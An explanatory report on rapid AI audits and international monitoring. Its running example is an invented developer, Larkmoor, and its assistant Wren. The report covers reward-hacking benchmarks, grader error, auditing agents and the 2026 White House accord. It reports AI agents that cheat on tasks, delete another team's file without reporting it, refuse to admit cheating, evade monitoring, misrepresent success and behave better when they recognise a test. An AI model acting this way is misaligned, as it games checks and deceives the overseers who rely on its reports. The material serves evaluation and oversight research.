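# Rapid audits and international monitoring of AI systems

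## Audits, monitoring and why their speed matters

In an AI audit, an outsider checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated claims or standards and reaches a finding, much as an accountant does with a company's books. AI auditing is new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or food supply chains, and that most outside assessors still work only from public information and public products.

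The proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. These models are hard to audit for two reasons. They change quickly, so a finding can be out of date before anyone acts on it, a problem faster audits are meant to address. The company, its computers and its customers are also often in different countries, so each government can see only part of the business. International monitoring is meant to give a fuller view.

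### One company, five kinds of check

Take an invented company, Larkmoor, which sells an assistant called Wren. Larkmoor has made two public claims: that Wren refuses to help anyone break into a computer, and that Larkmoor's staff investigate every serious incident within three days. (A serious incident is a harmful or dangerous event that a law or code requires a developer to report.)

An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might send Wren five hundred requests for help with break-ins and count the refusals. An **audit** uses such results, along with other evidence, to reach a finding. The auditor compares the refusal count with the first claim and the incident log with the second, and might find that Wren refused 496 of the 500 requests but that Larkmoor took nine days over two of its last six incidents. **Monitoring** is repeated or continuous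 observation. A tester who sends the five hundred requests every night is monitoring Larkmoor.

**Verification** means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping it. Suppose Larkmoor's government has signed a treaty that caps the computing power any company may use to train one model. An official who compares Larkmoor's chip and electricity records with the cap is verifying compliance. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for confirming any specific claim, so a "verified" safety claim in the auditing literature need not involve a treaty. In an **inspection**, people with a right of entry visit Larkmoor's offices or data centre to look at the machines, papers and staff, as nuclear inspectors do at an enrichment plant.

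### What the auditor may see

How much any of these people can conclude depends on what Larkmoor shows them, or what the law requires it to show. Brundage and colleagues list several things an auditor may need, including model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. One rough way to order these is by level of access.

| Access level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What stays out of reach |
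|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Wren as any customer gets it | Wren gave this answer to this request on this day | Whether the model refused or a separate filter did; anything unreleased |
| Test access | A fixed version of Wren, with filters off, perhaps before release | What the model can do once someone gets past the safeguards | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Internals and training | Trained parameters, written reasoning, training data and methods | Whether Wren showed signs of recognising the test; whether practice on similar questions inflated its score | What Larkmoor does with its models and its warnings |
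| Company records | Incident logs, computing budgets, minutes of safety decisions | Whether Larkmoor's own papers bear out its claims; whether they mention stronger models in use in-house | Whether the papers are complete |
| Staff and premises | Engineers in private interviews; the machines themselves | Whether daily practice matches the papers | Some forms of careful, deliberate deception |

The ladder requires less access to disprove a claim than to support it. A single transcript from the public product can disprove Larkmoor's first claim, but no number of refusals can prove it, because a cleverer request might still succeed and because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave unusually well (researchers call this evaluation awareness). So a critic needs little access, while a company that wants an audit to support its claim should have to grant a lot. An audit's assurance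 level, a grade for how much confidence its method and access can justify, rises with that access.

Brundage and colleagues expect public testing to become less useful over time. Companies may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, or withhold details that would help criminals bypass a safeguard. Systems are also growing more complicated, so a model's final answer reveals less about how the model reached it.

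Audits based only on documents also have limits. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, distinguishes reviewing how a company designed its tests from trying to run those tests again. A design review can establish that a biology quiz measures textbook knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, but it cannot catch a mistake that appears only when the test runs. Repeating the test can catch such a mistake, but it may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum concedes that both are often hard to get.

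### Notice, access, finding, remedy

Every check has four intervals. *Notice* runs from an event until someone who can check it learns of it. *Access* runs from then until the auditor has the accounts, documents or keys. *Finding* runs from then until there is a conclusion that someone can use, and *remedy* runs from that conclusion until the company or its product changes. The time to finding is the sum of the first three. If a request or a scheduled date triggers the check, the notice interval is zero.

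Suppose that on 1 March Wren, working unattended for a customer, breaks into another firm's server. The firm traces the intrusion and tells a regulator on 20 March. Lawyers agree on the terms of access on 19 April, testers report on 3 May, and Larkmoor ships a fix on 24 May. The time to finding is 63 days, and the public is exposed for 84 days. Testing ten times as fast would shorten the exposure by less than two weeks, while requiring Larkmoor to report the break-in within a day would shorten it by 18 days.

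The finding interval is also harder to shorten than the speed of computers would suggest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first set up access and learn how the model behaves on a small set of practice tasks. They then launch about a thousand runs, six for each task, which in theory take about a day. In practice the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers must look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it covers only one kind of evaluation, which is much less than an audit.

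Different people control how long each stage takes. Noticing a problem depends on reporting duties and on who happens to spot it. Getting access depends on who can compel it, reaching a finding depends on methods and staff, and fixing the problem depends on what follows a bad result. A scheme can be excellent at one stage and still be useless overall. For example, the power to fine a company is of little use to a regulator if nobody reports the incident.

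### What a delay costs

METR also maintains the best-known measure of how fast frontier AI is advancing, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to those times. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person.

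*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon of frontier models doubles about every 3.6 months. If *T* is the doubling time and *d* is the delay from an audit, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) during that delay. For a six-month audit the factor is 2^(6/3.6), so by the time the finding appears, the best models can manage tasks about 3.2 times as long as the audited model could. The factor is about 1.5 for a 60-day audit and about 1.1 for a 14-day audit. Keeping the growth below 25% leaves about 35 days for notice, access and the finding together.

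The answer depends on the doubling time, which older estimates put higher. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at about 131 days for models since 2023 and 196.5 days over the full record, which starts in 2019.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 131 days | Every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 14 days | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the six-month ratio between 2.9 and 3.6. METR (2026) itself warns that a model's horizon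 is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction because of the choice of tasks.

The ratio is harder to interpret. It compares task lengths, so it does not mean "3.2 times as dangerous". Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to thirty was much easier for them than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

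The tasks are also mostly software work with checkable answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work with less checkable answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside those companies. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate, by factors of 33 and 41, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. If he is right, an audit of how well a model does a researcher's everyday work goes out of date more slowly than the table implies. An audit of its hacking skills probably goes out of date at closer to the table's rate, because those skills are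 close to what METR measures.

### When the model stands still and the product moves

The calculation also assumes that the audited model was at the frontier on the day of the test and that the reader cares about the frontier. Larkmoor's customers may care only about Wren. If Larkmoor leaves Wren's parameters unchanged for six months, Wren is still the model that was audited, and the factor of 3.2 measures only the gap between Wren and newer models.

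Yet the audit may already be out of date. In those six months Larkmoor might give Wren a web browser and an email account, rewrite the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and sell it to hospitals. The auditor's five hundred requests covered none of this. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make a correct conclusion misleading "within days or weeks". They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. The finding on Wren might be limited to the version tested, without web access and under the instructions in use at the time.

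Sometimes the model does change quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counted it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. That is roughly sixteen days between releases, barely longer than METR needs for one evaluation. Customers could learn little about these changes from the product's name. Constantin's *'3x the speed and 60% of the cost'* (2026) reported that Neon replaced an earlier model, Argon, inside the Gemini app, so a finding about "the Gemini app" from early November could concern a model that the app no longer used.

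A new release sometimes brings only a small improvement, though. Neon scored one point higher than its predecessor, Carbon, on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Settings can make a bigger difference than that. On one test of reading documents, Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" effort setting and 28.0% at the setting above it. Others can repeat a test only if the auditor records the setting as well as the model's name.

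### Speed, depth and independence

An outsider with a customer account can start testing Wren within the hour and publish whatever they find. This kind of check is fast and independent but shallow. A deeper one requires Larkmoor's permission, which lets Larkmoor bargain over the terms. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Frontier Model Forum approvingly describes much the same arrangement from the developers' side, saying that they bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

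METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an auditor may have to concede in return for access. METR had unusually deep access to evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In exchange, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. This is much better than saying nothing, but readers still have to take the central judgement largely on METR's word, which audits are supposed to make unnecessary.

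This trade-off exists partly because access is voluntary. An inspector with a legal right to Larkmoor's records would not have to give up control over publication to see them, and an auditor with a standing contract would not lose thirty days to legal work each time. The rest of the trade-off would remain, because careful work takes time under any law. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose checking things at a pace that suits how quickly they change: periodic deep reviews of a company's governance and safety culture, a fresh review after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of a product's day-to-day behaviour.

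### Checks that stop at the border

A hypothetical AI company, Larkmoor, has its head office in one country, rents a data centre in a second and has most of its users in a third. The third country's regulator receives the complaints and can fine Larkmoor's local branch or block the app, but it cannot enter the data centre. Officials in the second country can count the chips, but the count won't show what they are computing. Officials in the first can demand the company's records but may feel little urgency, since few of the victims live there. If all three countries investigate, Larkmoor negotiates access three times, and a confidentiality clause may stop one agency from sharing its findings with the others.

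Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. Once copies of Wren are on computers abroad, ordering Larkmoor to withdraw or repair the model does not change those copies. Brundage and colleagues limit their scheme to closed models and accept that only part of it applies to open-weight ones.

Uneven rules also discourage companies from submitting to audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that if only careful companies are audited, they spend money and time that their rivals save, while the public stays exposed to the least careful firms. A country that audits strictly on its own can put its developers at the same disadvantage. One remedy is an international monitoring body, an organisation with a mandate to observe and report on the conduct of companies or states. It could negotiate access once and give every member the same findings.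 But it would have no police of its own, so its inspectors could enter Larkmoor's data centre only if the host country agreed.

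## Automated behaviour tests: Gray Swan's tracker and auditing agents

The fastest way to check an AI system is an automated behaviour test. Software puts the model through prepared situations, and another AI model usually grades what it did. Anyone with a customer account can run such a test from any country.

### How one model tests another

Suppose a tester wants to know whether Larkmoor's assistant, Wren, cheats at its work. The test might go like this:

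1. The tester writes scenarios. In one, a customer asks Wren to speed up a slow program, and Wren happens to be able to edit the file that records the program's speed.
2. An auditor model plays everyone and everything that Wren deals with. It writes the customer's messages, invents the files and returns plausible output whenever Wren runs a command.
3. A grader model reads the transcript and compares it with a written definition of cheating.
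4. People read some of the transcripts to see whether they agree with the grader.
5. The tester divides the number of runs with cheating by the total number of runs and publishes the rate.

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates the middle of this process. A researcher supplies short "seed instructions". Petri simulates an environment with suitable tools, runs the target model in it, adapts when the target does something unexpected, and picks out the most interesting transcripts. The researcher reads those and revises the scenarios. Anthropic's companion tool, Bloom, is more for measuring than exploring. The researcher describes one behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios to test how often and how severely it appears.

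An auditor that adapts is good at finding problems but less suited to comparing models, because it may test one model harder than another. Ranking models requires using the same scenarios for every model.

### Gray Swan's cheating scores

The security company Gray Swan launched a public ranking of this kind, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly.

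Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

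| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

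These are nine of the 20 models. The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

Twenty-five scenarios with five runs each make at least 125 runs per model. The true number is probably higher, since 4.1% is not a whole number of 125ths, which suggests that some scenarios have several variants. Either way, the samples are small. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, roughly as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0% falls just outside that interval, but it is uncertain too, so chance could easily explain the gap between these two models, though not the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7.

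Each score is also the mean of 25 scenario rates, so a model could reach 4.1% by cheating every time in one scenario and almost never in the other 24. For a customer whose work resembles that one scenario, its rate matters much more than the average. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps show such differences. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this means outsiders cannot rerun the test to check it.

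Google released Neon on 18 November, and its score was public by 3 December. The test, which does not depend on the developer's consent, therefore produced a finding within 15 days of release.

However, Gray Swan cannot fine xAI or make Google withdraw a model over a bad score, so the ranking works only if customers or embarrassed developers act on it. Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. According to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

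### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a model gets a perfect score over *n* runs. If it fails each run independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is about ln(20)/*n*. Since ln(20) is about 3.00, the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

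| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 125 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

(The shortcut is poor for tiny samples. It would give 60% for five runs.)

A model that never cheated in 125 runs could still cheat in about one run in 42. To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs with no failures. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 47,000 runs. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a hundred failures a day if Wren's customers start a million tasks a day.

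If each run takes an hour, 30,000 runs would take almost three and a half years in sequence, but 1,250 copies of the model working in parallel would finish them in a day. The cost is about the same either way, $60,000 at a hypothetical price of $2 per run, and every tenfold improvement in the bound multiplies it by ten. Running the tests in parallel suits a regulator with a tight deadline, who can often get more money more easily than more time.

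### More runs do not fix the scenarios

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the situations the tester sampled. If the 30,000 runs repeat the same 25 scenarios 1,200 times each, they provide almost no evidence about any other scenario.

Even if we generously assume that the 25 scenarios are a random draw from everything customers ask Wren to do, and that Wren never cheats in any of them, Wren could still cheat in up to 11% of real situations, by the same formula with a sample size of 25. Repeating each scenario another thousand times would not lower that figure. Lowering it requires new scenarios, which someone has to think of.

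Scores vary a lot between benchmarks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a different cheating benchmark, which is still in development. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs on it and Claude Fable 5.2 in about 10%, although both scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both benchmarks could be right, because they contain different temptations to cheat.

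Task difficulty is one likely reason. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, perhaps because honest solutions were harder to find. Simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit also removed about 88% of the cheating without reducing task success, so a cheating rate depends partly on how well the tester secured the environment.

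Real use is the obvious standard of comparison for automated tests because it isn't artificial. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success, also in about 2%. But these sessions cover only coding, and a new model has no such record on the day of its release, when a fast audit would be most useful.

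### When the grader is wrong

The calculations so far have assumed a perfect grader. Suppose instead that Wren cheats in 1 run in 1,000, and that the grader catches 90% of the cheating but also flags 1% of honest runs. Over 30,000 runs, Wren cheats 30 times. The grader catches 27 of these but also flags about 300 honest runs, so the tester would report a cheating rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

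People can correct this by reading the 327 flagged transcripts. Missed cheating is much harder to find. If a reader checks 300 unflagged transcripts and finds no cheating, the 3/*n* rule shows only that at most 1% of unflagged transcripts contain it, and that limit is ten times Wren's true cheating rate. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the tester also needs twice as many clean runs.

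How well AI graders detect cheating depends heavily on what they have to read. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, compared an AI grader's verdicts with human review, and found the grader "highly effective" in unambiguous cases. Meta's HackBench is a harder test. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes its 169 transcripts of AI research agents, in which people had marked the exact commands that amounted to cheating. The transcripts averaged 264 commands, and typically only one was a cheat. The best grader, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Some models flagged many normal commands, and others missed much of the cheating. Pointing to the exact command is harder than saying whether a run contained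 any cheating, so these scores probably understate how well the models would do as graders in a test like Gray Swan's.

HackBench also shows why hand-checking limits the speed of an audit. Its median transcript is over a million characters long. A person reading at an ordinary pace would need about eleven hours to finish it, and renting more computers would not shorten that time.

Careful grading can greatly change how much cheating an audit finds. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) notes that the US standards institute NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The security company Dreadnode, where Kouremetis works, then individually audited 1,518 runs from 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved it, often because the model had looked up a published solution. The set-ups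 differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to better grading. Asking the models whether they had cheated would not have been reliable either. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

The result of a behaviour test can depend on how the prompt defines its terms. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's Astra model to show "your ability to play chess" against a strong program. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. Five runs are very few, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to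 be luck. Hoang thinks a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them among its abilities. Astra's failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse, but a tester who counted all 20 runs as cheating would be measuring the prompt's ambiguity as well as the model's honesty.

Researchers have several remedies for grader error. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses software to detect when they are used, so no grader has to judge. This is reliable, but it only covers the planted shortcuts. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a process with several stages of review. Software scans the transcript for suspicious actions, an AI judge gives a verdict, and a second judge tries to overturn it. If the two disagree, a different model decides.

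Some developers take similar precautions with their own tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model, describes grading biology answers with a jury of three models from three companies. It also notes that the confidence intervals in its model comparisons do not account for systematic grading errors. Confidence intervals generally have this limitation, including those on public rankings.

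### Can auditing agents find planted flaws?

One way to test an auditor is to hide a flaw in a model and see whether the auditor finds it. Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025) used this method at Anthropic to test three AI agents, each built for a different job.

One agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, according to the announcement of *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. With only ten targets, the true detection rate could be from about 35% to 93%. Another agent wrote new tests for behaviours that a researcher described, and 88% of its tests measured what they should. A third agent investigated a model to work out its hidden goal, and an unofficial summary with the same title as the announced work gives its success rate as 13%. Finding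 odd behaviour seems to be much easier than explaining its cause.

These agents are more than a year old, and both they and the models they audit have changed. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing agents and their tools on the same targets.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, came closer to a real audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and mixed in two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but with so few models, the results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The researchers also did not train the saboteurs to hide their aims, and models that do so are more worrying.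 They conclude that their audit would notice if current Claude models were "overtly" trying to sabotage the company.

### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness can spoil a test even if the model has no secret plan. The clearest recent evidence comes from peralice's post of November 2026. The experiment placed models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

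peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint to behave. Still, if Fable 5.2 can recognise a test without being told, its low scores elsewhere may be too flattering. Some runs also looked cleaner than they were. peralice at first took several of the grader's accusations against Fable 5.2 for false alarms, and found on closer reading that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

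Evaluation awareness weakens the 3/*n* bound. If Wren recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs count as evidence, and the bound loosens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If Wren recognises every test, the clean runs are no evidence of how it behaves with customers. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the tests Wren recognises.

A model's written reasoning can help show that the model is cheating or suspects a test. In Thaman's benchmark, the reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. But an outsider with a customer account may not see that reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

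Developers have responded in different ways. During a DNA-design test, Beam searched its environment for files that looked like graders or expected answers. Its developers reply that the searches found nothing useful, and that three models with perfect scores differed widely in how much they searched or speculated about grading. This is a fair defence of a test of skill, but it would not be enough for a test of honesty, where the worry is that the model acts differently because it knows someone is looking. Anthropic's response, described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), has been to begin giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The company also wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

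### What one day can settle

METR needs at least a week or two for an evaluation, so a one-day test is realistic only if the scenarios, the grader and the computers are ready beforehand. A tester could then run a new version of Wren thousands of times overnight and spend the day reading the most serious transcripts.

By evening the tester could prove that Wren does a particular bad thing and estimate how often it does so in the test scenarios. The tester would also notice if the new version cheated far more than the old one. Such evidence is enough to refute a public claim by Larkmoor or justify delaying a release.

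A clean result would support only the much weaker claim that this version, with these settings, rarely fails in situations like those tested, provided that the grader misses little and Wren did not recognise the test. It would not show that Wren is safe in general. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists what a developer should be able to show about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on it or its successors: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during in-house use, and that its reasoning is open enough to reveal an attempt. An auditor can start on the tests with a customer account, but checking the other conditions requires training records, internal logs and the model's reasoning, and the company decides who sees those.

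## Outside auditors and the White House accord of 2026

In September 2026 six large AI companies promised the US government that each would bring in an outside auditor to check its safety controls.

### What the companies signed

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

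1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other people's systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
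4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The mention of models getting into other people's systems followed recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models under test had reached beyond their test environments.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open that the measures could later become law.

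*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates set on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engaged an auditor from outside the company |
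| 31 December 2026 | Published a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, convened independent directors to check that it is keeping the accord |

As Stan points out, the accord sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could therefore keep its promise about auditors by signing a contract on December 31. The accord also has no penalty for missing a deadline, whereas the EU can fine the same companies under its own law.

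The dates are also in an awkward order. An auditor who starts on 31 December may have to wait a month for the minimum standards the company will be judged against. The board committee should meet by the day those standards are due, so it may have to review compliance before it has an audit to read.

The December wording is looser than the accord's, too. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is a narrower job than assessing a company's controls. If Larkmoor, the invented developer of the assistant Wren, had signed the accord, it could pay a firm to run behaviour tests on Wren every night and claim to have met the December commitment, even if the firm never read Larkmoor's incident log.

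### Four levels of assurance

The value of such an audit depends on its depth. In January, Brundage and colleagues had published a scale for measuring that depth, with four AI Assurance Levels. The scale is useful, although some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from more auditing.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can be confident about | Rough cost |
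|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Typically a few weeks | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | One system has no glaring problems, if the company has told the truth | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; computing and decision records; past incidents; interviews across the company | Practice matches policy in the areas sampled, unless the company is hiding something | $1 million or more |
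| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | The company has no large secret training runs and few other hidden problems | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and tests of the chips | The findings hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

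The cost figures are loose estimates, which the authors give "with very high uncertainty".

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. Suppose Larkmoor's engineers use an unreleased model, Heron, that has none of Wren's filters. A level 1 auditor tests Wren, reads an organisation chart and largely takes Larkmoor's word for the rest, so she will probably never hear of Heron. At level 2 she interviews engineers and samples the logs, and may find Heron unless Larkmoor is hiding it. At level 3 she can see how Larkmoor uses all its computing power, which makes a large model hard to hide. At level 4 she also checks the chips, in case Larkmoor has forged the computing records.

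Overlooking Heron would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from only part of it. They describe several others. An auditor might test different settings from the ones customers use. She might find that Wren refuses to write a break-in program but miss that it will write the pieces in separate conversations. Or she might praise the public product's security while Wren's trained parameters are stored on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without any filters.

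Level 4 is not yet feasible, mainly because the company owns the machines that produce the evidence. Ordinary logs can't rule out deception if the company can edit them. The auditor would need chips that can prove what they are running, logs that reveal any tampering, and cryptographic records that tie each finished model to the computation that produced it. These tools would have to work across a company's whole infrastructure, and researchers are far from achieving that. In one trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected areas of Nvidia chips to run an evaluation that kept each side's secrets hidden from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

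Level 4 also needs several mutually independent audit teams, and probably government involvement, because some of the evidence may bear on national security. The January paper estimated that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but it described both dates as uncertain. Even at level 4, auditors could miss a new evasion method or chips tampered with before delivery.

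### What the accord could deliver

The accord's published terms don't specify the auditor's access, the length of the audit or its scope, so they don't guarantee any of the four levels. A company could hire a firm to read its safety policies and write a letter about them. That would fall short of even level 1, which includes testing the model with its filters off.

The terms could support level 2 at best. An auditor can hardly tell whether a company's controls work without seeing its incident records and release decisions and talking to the people who made those decisions, all of which is level 2 evidence. The board committee also gives the auditor someone to report to besides the managers whose work she is judging. If a company hires an auditor in December and opens its records at once, the auditor might deliver a level 2 finding in the spring or summer of 2027. Only level 1 is realistic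 for a January board meeting, and only if the auditor starts early.

Level 3 cannot be reached under these terms because it requires an auditor with the authority to examine anything that worries her and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself. The accord provides for neither. A company could volunteer some of this access and later withdraw it.

The signatories could have committed to level 2 in September, although that would have been ambitious. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026, given some investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods.

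### An audit from scope to report

Suppose Larkmoor wants a level 1 audit of a new version of Wren, and agrees to open its incident log as well.

The auditor and Larkmoor first agree on the *scope*. They list the claims to check, such as Wren's refusal to help with break-ins and Larkmoor's three-day limit for investigating incidents, and write down what the audit will leave out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope later, because under a narrow scope a company can technically keep its promises while the main danger goes unexamined.

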